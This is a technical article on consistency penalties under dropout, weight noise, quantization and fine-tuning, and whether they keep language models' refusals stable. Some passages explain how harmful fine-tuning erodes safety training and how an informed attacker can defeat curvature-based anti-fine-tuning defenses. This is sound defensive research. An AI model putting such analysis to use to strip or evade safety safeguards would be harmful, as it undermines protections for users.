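# Consistency Regularization Under Internal Perturbation and the Stability of Model Behavior

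## What a consistency penalty is and which perturbations it uses

Consistency regularization is a method of training neural networks so that their output stays the same when something irrelevant changes. At each training step, the network processes the same example twice, with a disturbance in at least one of the two runs. Training then minimizes a loss with two terms: the ordinary one, which measures error on the task, and the consistency penalty, which measures the distance between the two outputs. In early uses, the disturbance was often a change to the input, such as shifting an image by a few pixels. It can also be an internal perturbation, a change made inside the network by dropout, noise, rounding the weights, or updating them slightly.

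Developers often round a language model's weights to save memory, and people who download a model often train it further on their own data. Either change can weaken the effects of safety training, which is why consistency penalties, a technique from image classification, have become interesting for AI safety.

### What a language model outputs and what can disturb it

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. For the context "So long and thanks for", the example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

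The model computes the probabilities last, after the text has passed through many layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, called activations, with stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model computes new activations for each input. The final layer gives each token a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

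During training, dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average the same, so each pass runs through a slightly different subnetwork. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Weight noise adds a small random number to each weight, and activation noise does the same to activations. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety-trained chat models under both kinds of noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The weight noise had the same absolute scale everywhere, while the activation noise grew with the spread of the activations it was added to.

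Quantization stores a model's weights or activations with fewer bits. Four bits can encode only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both, which is a much harsher setting.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, also changes the weights, but it moves them in directions that lower the loss on the new data. A model that tolerates random noise of a certain size may therefore fail under an update of the same size in a chosen direction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap for disturbed inputs, where a classifier smoothed with random noise often remains very sensitive to a tiny change in one particular direction.

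### The general form and its history

Most consistency penalties fit one formula:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\Big[ D\big(p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\xi)\big)\Big]$$

θ is the weights, x is an input, and ξ is a randomly drawn disturbance. D measures how far the disturbed output is from a target output, 𝔼 is an average over inputs and disturbances, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The task loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, while the penalty can be computed without one.

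The idea came from semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no labels, because a penalty that needs no labels can use all of them. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, penalized disagreement among disturbed versions of one network. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, ran each image through the network twice, with different dropout and noise, and called this the Π-model. With 500 labeled photographs of house numbers, it cut the error rate from 35% to 7%. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that the same basic idea had by then appeared under three names. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, improved the target by taking it from a running average of the network's own past weights. Miyato and colleagues instead improved the disturbance,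 by searching for the small input change that alters the output most.

*Fraternal Dropout* (Żołna, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) then applied dropout consistency to language models, which at the time were recurrent networks, and used it where every example had a label. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did so for transformers, the architecture of today's models. More recent work mostly perturbs the prompt. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), researchers have used consistency training against sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals) and drift in a model's persona.

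### Perturbation, target and distance

Using the formula requires choosing a perturbation, a target and a distance. Africa and Mani (2026) use a slightly broader formula in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* and make a similar point, that these choices determine what kind of agreement the training enforces.

The survey *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022) lists Gaussian weight noise, dropout and adversarial noise as the usual ways to perturb the model itself. Bachman and colleagues observe that input noise is formally a special case of perturbing the model, because it is equivalent to disturbing a first layer that copies the input. The reverse does not hold, so training on perturbed inputs can't stand in for every change to the model. Training on reworded prompts, for example, never exposes the model to rounded weights, so its results provide little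 direct evidence about quantization.

The target can be a second perturbed pass, as in the Π-model and fraternal dropout. Training then moves both outputs toward each other. Żołna and colleagues show that, with squared distance, the expected penalty is exactly twice the variance of the output across dropout masks, summed over the output's components. However, a network that gives the same answer to every input also has a penalty of zero. Laine and Aila ran into a similar problem and had to raise the penalty's weight λ slowly from zero over the first 80 training epochs, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a solution that classified nothing. Żołna and colleagues, who had labels for every example, did not see this problem and kept λ constant.

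The target can also be the undisturbed model. Implementations often treat one side of the comparison as a constant when they compute the weight update, so that only the other side is adjusted to match. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to prevent both sides from converging on a uniform distribution. Tarvainen and Valpola's averaged copy does change, but slowly. For most of training, each step kept 99.9% of the old average and mixed in 0.1% of the current weights.

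For safety, the most natural target is a frozen reference model, a copy that the developer saves after safety training and never updates. Its outputs cannot drift, and the trained model can no longer bring the penalty to zero by collapsing to one constant answer. But the trained model inherits the reference's errors. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a related hazard, confirmation bias, in which a network that learns from its own outputs may learn its own errors. Africa and Mani extend this concern to alignment, where a consistency penalty may reinforce a bad behavior that is stable under the chosen perturbation.

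For the distance, the commonest choice with language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal and depends on their order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

KL divergence is approximately quadratic in small changes to the weights, with coefficients that come from the Fisher information matrix. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare a model's outputs across differently worded versions of one task. Squared distance is simpler, and it also works on raw scores or on activations inside the network. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares training a model to match outputs with training it to match activations. Tarvainen and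 Valpola got their best results with squared distance rather than KL divergence.

### A worked example

Suppose a chat model receives a harmful request, and lump all its possible replies into "refuse" and "comply". Under one dropout mask the score for refusing is 2.2 higher than the score for complying, and softmax gives P = (0.90, 0.10). Under another mask the gap shrinks to 1.4, which gives Q = (0.80, 0.20). The two KL divergences are

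$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 = 0.044$$

Their mean is about 0.041. With λ = 5, the penalty adds 0.20 to the loss. If "refuse" is the correct answer, the task losses of the two passes are 0.105 and 0.223, which sum to 0.33, so the penalty makes up about 38% of the total loss.

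The penalty falls as the two distributions approach each other, regardless of where they meet. It is zero whether they agree at 0.85 refusal or at 0.30. Only the task loss, or a reference model that refuses, favors the safer meeting point. The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the distance measure. For the same pair of distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.010 and the squared distance is 0.020, so a weight that suits one measure may be far too strong or too weak for another.

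A real model produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position of the reply, so the implementation has to combine these distributions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* averages them over the reply, then compares the averages. This takes little compute, but it could hide a disagreement confined to the opening words, where refusals often begin.

### Loss-robust training is a different method

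Many safety methods disturb the model during training without ever comparing two outputs. They compute the ordinary loss on the disturbed model and minimize its average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\xi}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x;\xi),\, y)\,\big]$$

This is loss-robust training, which needs a correct answer y for every example. It can rank two models differently than a consistency penalty does. For example, a model that refuses with probability 0.99 in one pass and 0.90 in the other is safer in both passes than the model in the worked example. Its average task loss is lower (0.06 against 0.16), but its mean KL divergence is higher (0.11 against 0.04).

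*Aligned but Fragile* uses loss-robust training, though its method is easy to mistake for a consistency penalty. Liu and colleagues measure fragility as the average rise in the safety loss when random noise is added to the weights. To reduce it, they shift the weights slightly in a random direction and then by the same amount in the opposite direction, compute the loss each time, and use the difference to estimate which way to update the weights. Like the Π-model, the method evaluates the model under two perturbations, but its update uses only the two losses and doesn't compare the output distributions.

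The same distinction applies to methods that perturb the input. Adversarial training looks for the change that most increases the error against the true label, whereas Miyato and colleagues replace that label with the model's own current output. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) also lists adversarial training and consistency methods as separate families, though it notes that some methods combine them.

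The two approaches coincide in the special case of logistic regression, a model with a single layer. Bachman and colleagues show that its average loss under dropout equals the undisturbed loss plus the average KL divergence from the undisturbed output to the disturbed one. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all scores, minus the score of the correct class. If the noise leaves each score unchanged on average, the individual scores cancel, and both the average increase in loss and the average KL divergence equal the average increase in the logarithmic term. Consistent with this, a small deep network tested on handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.05% with ordinary dropout and 1.08% with a KL penalty and the task loss applied only to the undisturbed network.

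This gives some basis for reasoning from one group to the other. But the derivation assumes noise that averages out, and the effects of rounding and fine-tuning don't average out that way. Results from loss-robust safety training are therefore evidence about consistency penalties only by analogy.

### Safety behavior and how to measure it

Safety behavior is what a model learned for safety reasons, mainly refusing harmful requests. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) defines it in practice as the proportion of harmful responses, which requires a judge of what counts as harmful. Scores vary with the judge, so gaps of a few points between papers that use different judges mean little. For the undisturbed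 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, Liu and colleagues got an ASR of 10.7% with the classifier of the HarmBench test set, 8.3% with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and 13.3% by checking whether replies opened with a standard refusal phrase.

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A consistency penalty can change calibration without changing any of the model's top answers, because it acts on the whole probability distribution over answers.

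It is unclear whether such a penalty could preserve safety behavior after release. In dropout consistency, the trainer chooses the perturbation and draws a new one at every step. After release, other people choose it. A company may compress the model, a customer may fine-tune it on harmless data, or an attacker may fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A developer can train against the actual rounding used in quantization, but an attacker's fine-tuning may take thousands of steps in a direction the developer never sampled.

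## Mathematical analysis: what the penalty controls and where its guarantees stop

When small random noise is added to the weights, a consistency penalty lowers the Fisher information, a quantity from classical statistics. The calculation behind this result also shows how a model can reach a low penalty without becoming safer. The same calculation applies to rounding under extra assumptions, but it describes fine-tuning poorly because training determines the direction in which the weights move.

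### From weight noise to the Fisher information

Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply y to prompt x, and add a small change δ to the weights. The KL divergence from the original output to the changed one is the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta+\delta}(y \mid x)$ over replies drawn from the original model. For small δ, the changed term is approximately

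$$\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y \mid x) \approx \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \delta^\top g_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_y\,\delta$$

Here $g_y$ lists how fast the log-probability of y changes with each weight, and $H_y$ holds the second derivatives.

The middle term drops out of the average. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so any gain for one reply comes out of the others, and $g_y$ averages to zero. Differentiating the same identity a second time shows that the average of $H_y$ is minus the average of $g_y g_y^\top$. That second average is the Fisher information matrix F, which leaves

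$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[g_y g_y^\top\big]$$

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) start from this expansion in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* and point out that it needs only unlabeled data, because the model itself generates the replies y.

Now let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. The noise on two different weights is independent, so their product averages to zero, while the square of each weight's noise averages to σ². Only the diagonal of F survives:

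$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i F_{ii} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

If both passes carry independent noise, the difference between them has twice the variance, and the expected penalty doubles.

The diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared change in the log-probability of the model's own reply per unit change in that weight. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) interprets this entry as the weight's importance to the prediction. The trace is the sum of these entries. It also equals the average squared length of the whole gradient, which is how *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) estimates it. When the trace is small, no large group of weights has much influence on the output at their current values.

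The formula can be extended to rounding errors, although they are not Gaussian. In *FIT*, Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022) treat quantization as noise that has mean zero and is uncorrelated between weights, so each layer contributes its Fisher trace times its average squared rounding error. Removing one bit doubles the gap between neighboring values and quadruples the squared error, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the expected divergence by about 256. Zandonati and colleagues tested their metric on hundreds of quantization settings for image networks, and it predicted final performance without retraining. The assumptions can fail, however. If the errors in a layer have a nonzero mean, that mean adds another term. Some quantization methods also deliberately correlate the errors by rounding one weight to offset the error in another.

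### A low penalty without safety

A model with one noisy weight shows what can make the Fisher information small. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + wx)}}$$

where w is the weight that receives noise, x is the activation it multiplies, and b is the contribution of the rest of the network. The log-probability of refusing changes with w at the rate x(1−p), and that of complying at the rate −xp. Averaging the squares gives

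$$F = p\,x^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,x^2p^2 = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

| Activation x | Refusal probability p | Fisher information | Expected KL at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.0036 | 0.00002 |

A developer hopes for the last row, where refusal is as likely as in the second row but hardly depends on w, because other parts of the network support it. In the third row, the model has become more confident but depends on w as much as before. The penalty is just as low in the fourth row, where the model complies 99% of the time. A model that refuses every request with near certainty, including harmless ones, would also have a penalty close to zero.

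The task loss rules out complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but not extreme confidence. Like the consistency penalty, it keeps falling as the probability of the correct answer approaches 1. Both terms therefore push a model toward overconfidence, and calibration experiments are needed to determine whether it becomes overconfident in practice.

The type of noise also determines which constant models count as stable. When b and w are both zero, the model refuses every input with probability 0.5, and the Fisher information is at its maximum for the given x because added noise easily moves the output. Dropout instead removes the activation, which contributes nothing when its weight is zero. The same model therefore has a dropout penalty of zero, which is the collapse that Laine and Aila had to avoid.

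The approximation is reasonably accurate in this example. For x = 2 and p = 0.9, a change of 0.5 in w gives an estimated divergence of 0.045. The true value is 0.035 if the change makes refusal more likely and 0.059 if it makes refusal less likely, with an average of 0.047.

The factor p(1−p) appears in real networks too. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived the curvature of the loss for the last layer of a classifier and found that it shrinks as the predicted probability approaches 1. Low curvature, or flatness, means that the loss changes little when the weights do. They multiplied the last-layer weights of trained image classifiers by 0.25 to 50, without retraining. Larger multipliers made the network more confident and therefore flatter. Under a weak attack on the images, the loss then stayed almost constant for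 longer before it shot up.

They also followed a stronger attack step by step. Curvature peaked as the image crossed the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. These results come from image classifiers under input attacks, but the same algebra applies to language models, so a model that complies with near certainty would be in a region just as flat as one that refuses with near certainty.

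### From KL divergence to refusal rates

A developer cares about refusals and not about KL divergence as such. Pinsker's inequality connects them. For any event, such as "the reply is a refusal", the probabilities p and q under two distributions satisfy

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change in refusal probability to 10 percentage points, and 0.005 limits it to 5. Because the limit depends on the square root of the divergence, halving the limit requires dividing the divergence by four. A limit of 1 point requires a divergence of 0.0002. In the worked example in the previous section, the divergence of 0.037 gives a limit of 13.6 points, and the actual change was 10 points.

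The KL divergence in this inequality is that of the whole reply. It is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the text that the original model might have written up to that point. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.2 over 200 tokens, which makes the limit 32 points. If the first five tokens settle whether the model refuses, only their divergence matters. At 0.001 each, the limit would be 5 points, but a per-token average does not show how much of the total falls on those five.

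Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem. Suppose the mean divergence is 0.005, but all of it comes from 1% of the prompts. Each of those has a divergence of 0.5, which is enough for the refusal probability to fall from 0.90 to 0.43. The divergence also has to be measured on prompts that test the behavior of interest, because a low divergence on cooking questions places no limit on the divergence for requests about weapons. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss of a safety skill as the drop in the log-probability of ideal replies to the prompts that test it. If the original model matches those ideal replies exactly, this loss equals the KL divergence on those prompts.

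R-Drop, which penalizes the divergence between two dropout passes, comes with a guarantee of the same square-root form. Liang and colleagues prove that if the average divergence between the passes is at most ε, then

$$\big|L_{\text{full}} - \mathbb{E}_\xi[L_{\text{dropout}}]\big| \le c\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the full network, $L_{\text{dropout}}$ is the loss under a dropout mask ξ, and c depends on how steeply the softmax function can change. The proof is for a linear model followed by a normalization layer, and it concerns only the step from training with dropout to running without it. It doesn't extend to transformers, or to noise, rounding and fine-tuning.

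### The average direction and the worst one

Random noise tests the average direction in weight space. A more demanding test looks for the worst change of a given length ρ. For an ordinary loss L with gradient ∇L and matrix of second derivatives H, the two tests give

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, L(\theta+\delta) \approx L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) \approx L + \rho\,\|\nabla L\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H)$$

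The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and λ_max is the largest curvature. The gradient averages out of the first formula because random noise pushes up the slope as often as down, but it stays in the second because the worst change goes straight up the slope. Sharpness-aware training minimizes the second quantity. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to justify a safety version called ShaPO. The zeroth-order refinement of Liu and colleagues samples random directions, so it works on the average change.

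The KL divergence has no gradient term in either case, because it is zero when the weights are unchanged and can't be negative. Kim and colleagues show that its worst case is about ½ρ²λ_max(F). According to Springer and colleagues, a random change of the same length produces an average divergence of ½ρ²Tr(F)/n, where n is the number of weights. The worst-case divergence is therefore larger by a factor of nλ_max(F)/Tr(F).

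That factor is very large in practice because a few directions account for most of the curvature. Kim and colleagues note that in classifiers, the number of these directions is related to the number of classes C, so the largest curvature makes up more than 1/C of the total. For a ten-class network with a million weights, the worst change then does over 100,000 times as much damage as a random one of equal length. A penalty on the average reduces the worst case somewhat, since the largest curvature can't exceed the trace, but it can also lower the trace by flattening directions that were already harmless.

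The worst-case expansion can be solved for a safe radius, the largest change that keeps the loss under some threshold τ. Yang and colleagues estimate it as

$$\delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2(\tau - L)}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}$$

Leaving out the gradient term can make the radius too large. With a margin τ − L of 0.1 and a largest curvature of 100, the radius without that term is 0.045. If the gradient has length 10, the full formula gives 0.0095, less than a quarter of that.

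At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss may well be near zero, but the gradients for single examples usually are not. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, demonstrates this with a dataset of three examples that have the same input. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Walter and colleagues derived a robustness certificate, a proven limit on how much the loss can rise within a given distance, and left out the gradient for a model at a minimum. In Opazo's example, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times the certificate's limit.

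Opazo's repaired bound, which keeps the gradient term, covers changes to the activations entering the last layer, not changes to the weights. It held in all 71,680 measurements on five trained image classifiers but was tight only for very small changes. For a change of 0.001% of the activations' length, the bound was typically 4% above the true increase in loss, and for a change of 1% it was 38 times too high.

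Safety training has the same structure as Opazo's example. A model trained on harmful and harmless requests together can reach a point where the pull toward refusing and the pull toward complying balance on average. Many individual requests would still have a steep slope, which a certificate for the average would not detect.

### Flatness depends on how the weights are scaled

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different curvature. Walter and colleagues attribute this objection to work by Dinh and colleagues from 2017. To see it, replace the weight w in the refuse/comply model with a product of two weights, a and c, as if the signal passed through two layers. With noise on both, the trace of the Fisher information is

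$$\mathrm{Tr}(F) = x^2\,p(1-p)\,(a^2 + c^2)$$

For a = c = 1, the last factor is 2. For a = 10 and c = 0.1, it is 100.01. The product ac is 1 in both cases, so both settings give the same answer to any given request, but the expected penalty is about 50 times larger in the second case.

This matters less for the penalty than for comparisons between models. Noise of a fixed size disturbs the unbalanced network more, because 0.1 is as large as the whole weight c, and the penalty correctly measures this response. But if training lowered the penalty 50-fold just by rebalancing a and c, the network would be no more robust to rounding. Quantization usually sets its step size in proportion to the range of the weights, so a layer with weights ten times larger also gets errors ten times larger. A 5% error in a or in c changes the product by 5% in either network. Similarly, the last-layer scaling in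 Walter and colleagues' experiment makes a classifier look flatter without changing the chance that rounding flips its top answer.

One remedy is to make the noise proportional to the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues did not do this, so the differences they found between models in weight-noise tests partly reflect how the weights happen to be scaled.

Some measures of flatness can also change when the classifier's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix changes all the raw scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. Opazo shows that the curvature measure used by Walter and colleagues can grow without limit under such shifts. Switching to another standard parameterization of the same classifier doubles the measure on average. The Fisher information for the final layer depends only on the probabilities and the incoming activations, so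 these shifts do not affect a KL penalty under weight noise, though rescaling layers can.

### Why random noise says little about fine-tuning

Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to a model with 8 billion weights produces a change of total length σ√n, or about 89. This length is spread over 8 billion directions, so the noise typically moves the model by only 0.001 along any direction fixed in advance. Fine-tuning concentrates its movement, so an update of length 1 moves the model by 1 along the update's own direction, a thousand times as far as the noise typically does. Because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, the update causes a million times as much divergence in that direction.

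Suppose that 100 directions have a curvature of 1,000 each and all the others have zero curvature. The noise of length 89 then produces an expected KL divergence of 0.05. An update of length 0.03 along one of the 100 sensitive directions produces a divergence of 0.45, which is nine times as large, although the update is about 3,000 times shorter than the noise.

Measured distances show a similar disproportion. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, moved its weights by 0.071. Noise with σ = 0.003, which the model tolerates well on safety tests, moves them by about 251 in total. But the noise moves them only 0.003 in the direction of the AdvBench update, so the update goes about 24 times as far in that direction.

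Springer and colleagues prove, as a baseline, that fine-tuning on an unrelated task would be nearly harmless if it moved the weights in a random direction. With n weights and d sensitive directions, only about d/n of the squared length of a random update lies along the sensitive directions. They argue that real fine-tuning differs from this baseline because its updates follow the structure of the task and the sensitive directions shift as the weights change.

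Their main result concerns an update that starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. After training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where θ* is the starting point, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and ∇g describes how this gradient changes from place to place. The first term points away from danger, but the second may not, because the slope turns as the model moves. If the second term has a component in the sensitive directions, the model's movement into them grows like t², and the loss of safety grows at least like t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. A defense that blocks the sensitive directions once, at the start, would not prevent this drift.

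Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but this is true only under their conditions. The proof assumes that the original model is perfectly safe (a weaker condition would also do), that training has only just begun, and that the turning toward sensitive directions is not negligible. Their experiments tested the geometric premises rather than the fourth-power relationship. In two small chat models, most of the curvature on safe replies was in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, the update generally overlapped more with those directions for datasets that damaged safety than for benign ones. With LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, the overlap predicted the damage less clearly.

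In a consistency penalty, the direction of the perturbation matters more than its size. Noise scaled to the same norm as a fine-tuning update still perturbs the model very little along the few directions that fine-tuning uses. A penalty that takes a few actual fine-tuning steps as its perturbation would sample much more relevant directions, but the formulas in this section don't show that its protection would extend to steps it has not sampled.

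### Guarantees against any fine-tuning

There is one bound that covers every possible fine-tuning run, including an attacker's. Chen and colleagues obtain it with randomized smoothing, a technique originally meant for disturbed inputs. Instead of running the model with its exact weights, the user adds fresh Gaussian noise to them. Let s be the average safety score of this noisy model before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Δ be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. The score of the noisy model afterward is at least

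$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise turns each model into a cloud of possible weights. If the two clouds are close together relative to their width, they mostly overlap, and no test can produce very different average scores for them. The bound needs no assumption about the shape of the network or the intentions of whoever trains it.

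The guarantee is far too weak for actual fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' example uses σ = 0.003 and a score of at least 0.9 under noise. If that score is exactly 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, which they give as the radius of the guaranteed region. Their shortest fine-tuning run, on AdvBench, covered a distance of 0.071, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. In their appendix, they mention σ = 0.03 instead, but even that would guarantee a score of only 0.14 for this run. An ordinary run on the instruction dataset Alpaca covered 3.14, which is far outside the region for either value of σ.

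The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model, so it does not hold if someone downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs the result without noise. A consistency penalty could in principle improve the bound by allowing a larger σ at the same score. But to guarantee a score of even 50% after the AdvBench run, from a starting score of 0.9, σ would have to reach 0.055, about 18 times the value in the example.

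Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it has to cover the worst direction, which normal fine-tuning does not take. They suggest that in practice Gaussian noise does at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, because training meant to improve a model should harm it less than random noise. This is doubtful, because fine-tuning improves performance on the new data and nothing in its loss protects refusals. In their own plots, performance fell faster along the Alpaca direction than along random ones.

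They have a better reply to Walter and colleagues' finding that flatness protects only locally. Fine-tuning a large model moves the weights very little, they argue, so local protection may be enough. This is plausible for benign training that stays close to the original data. It doesn't help against harmful training, which can do damage with very small changes to the weights.

Earlier defenses that try to make harmful fine-tuning slow or difficult also lacked theoretical guarantees, according to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a defense that deliberately uses the effect behind the scaling objection. It inflates some of a network's weight matrices and inserts layers that compensate, so the outputs stay the same while the curvature becomes as large as the developer likes. High curvature forces an optimizer to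 take tiny steps, which makes training very slow.

This is the reverse of what a consistency penalty is meant to do, and Rosati and colleagues warn that simply flattening the landscape could help an attacker by permitting larger steps. The two aims don't strictly conflict, because the penalty lowers the curvature of the model's outputs on the training prompts, while the attacker's speed depends on the curvature of the harmful training loss. But both depend on the same weights, so flattening the first may also flatten the second. High curvature doesn't offer lasting protection either. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such defenses including their own, an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by adding layers, with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model.

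## Experiments on accuracy and generalization

Most early experiments with internal consistency penalties aimed to improve accuracy rather than stability. Researchers trained one model with the penalty and one without, then compared their scores on new examples with the dropout or noise switched off. A higher score for the model trained with the penalty means the penalty reduced overfitting, in which a model memorizes details of its training data that don't carry over to other data. This comparison tests stability only indirectly, because nothing disturbs the model while it answers.

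### R-Drop

R-Drop applies the penalty to dropout in a very simple form. Liang and colleagues run each training example through the network twice with independent dropout masks, which gives two output distributions, P₁ and P₂. For an input x with correct answer y and a penalty weight α, the loss is

$$L = -\log P_1(y \mid x) - \log P_2(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2) + \mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,P_1)\Big]$$

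At each training step, R-Drop puts two copies of every example into one batch, computes both passes in a single run, and updates the weights through both. The trained model runs once per input without dropout, so R-Drop adds no computation after training.

Its largest gains came in machine translation, which is usually measured by BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation. Liang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the IWSLT datasets, each with about 170,000 sentence pairs between English and German, French, Spanish or Chinese. With α = 5, the average score over eight translation directions rose from 32.44 to 34.68. The gains were smaller on larger datasets. Scores rose from 29.12 to 30.91 on 4.5 million English–German pairs and from 42.69 to 43.95 on 36 million English–French pairs, both records in 2021.

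Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The average score over eight tasks rose from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, two pretrained image models each gained about 0.4 points of accuracy.

These GLUE scores probably overstate R-Drop's benefit a little, because they come from the development sets and the researchers chose α separately for each task from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. On MNLI, the largest GLUE task, raising α from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered BERT-base's score by 2.2 points, more than the 1.7 points that R-Drop had gained there. Translation was less sensitive to α, as every value from 1 to 10 beat ordinary training.

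### Which part of R-Drop helps

R-Drop processes twice as many examples per step as ordinary training, which might help by itself. Liang and colleagues tested this on German-to-English translation:

| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.64 |
| Double batch of different sentences | 34.93 |
| Two dropout passes without the KL term | 34.93 |
| R-Drop | 37.25 |
| R-Drop with three passes | 37.30 |

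The extra passes account for only 0.29 of the 2.61 points, so almost all of the gain comes from the penalty. R-Drop also beat an ensemble of six separately trained models, which scored 36.92 and takes six times as much computation to run.

A step took about 10 milliseconds with R-Drop and 9 with the double batch, so the KL term adds little time, although doubling the batch adds a considerable amount. To make the comparison fairer, Liang and colleagues halved the number of distinct examples per R-Drop step. After 30 minutes, R-Drop trailed by 31.56 to 33.62. It was slightly ahead after 90 minutes and reached 36.39 after five hours. Applying the penalty only every few steps sped up early training, but the model then overfitted and ended with a lower score.

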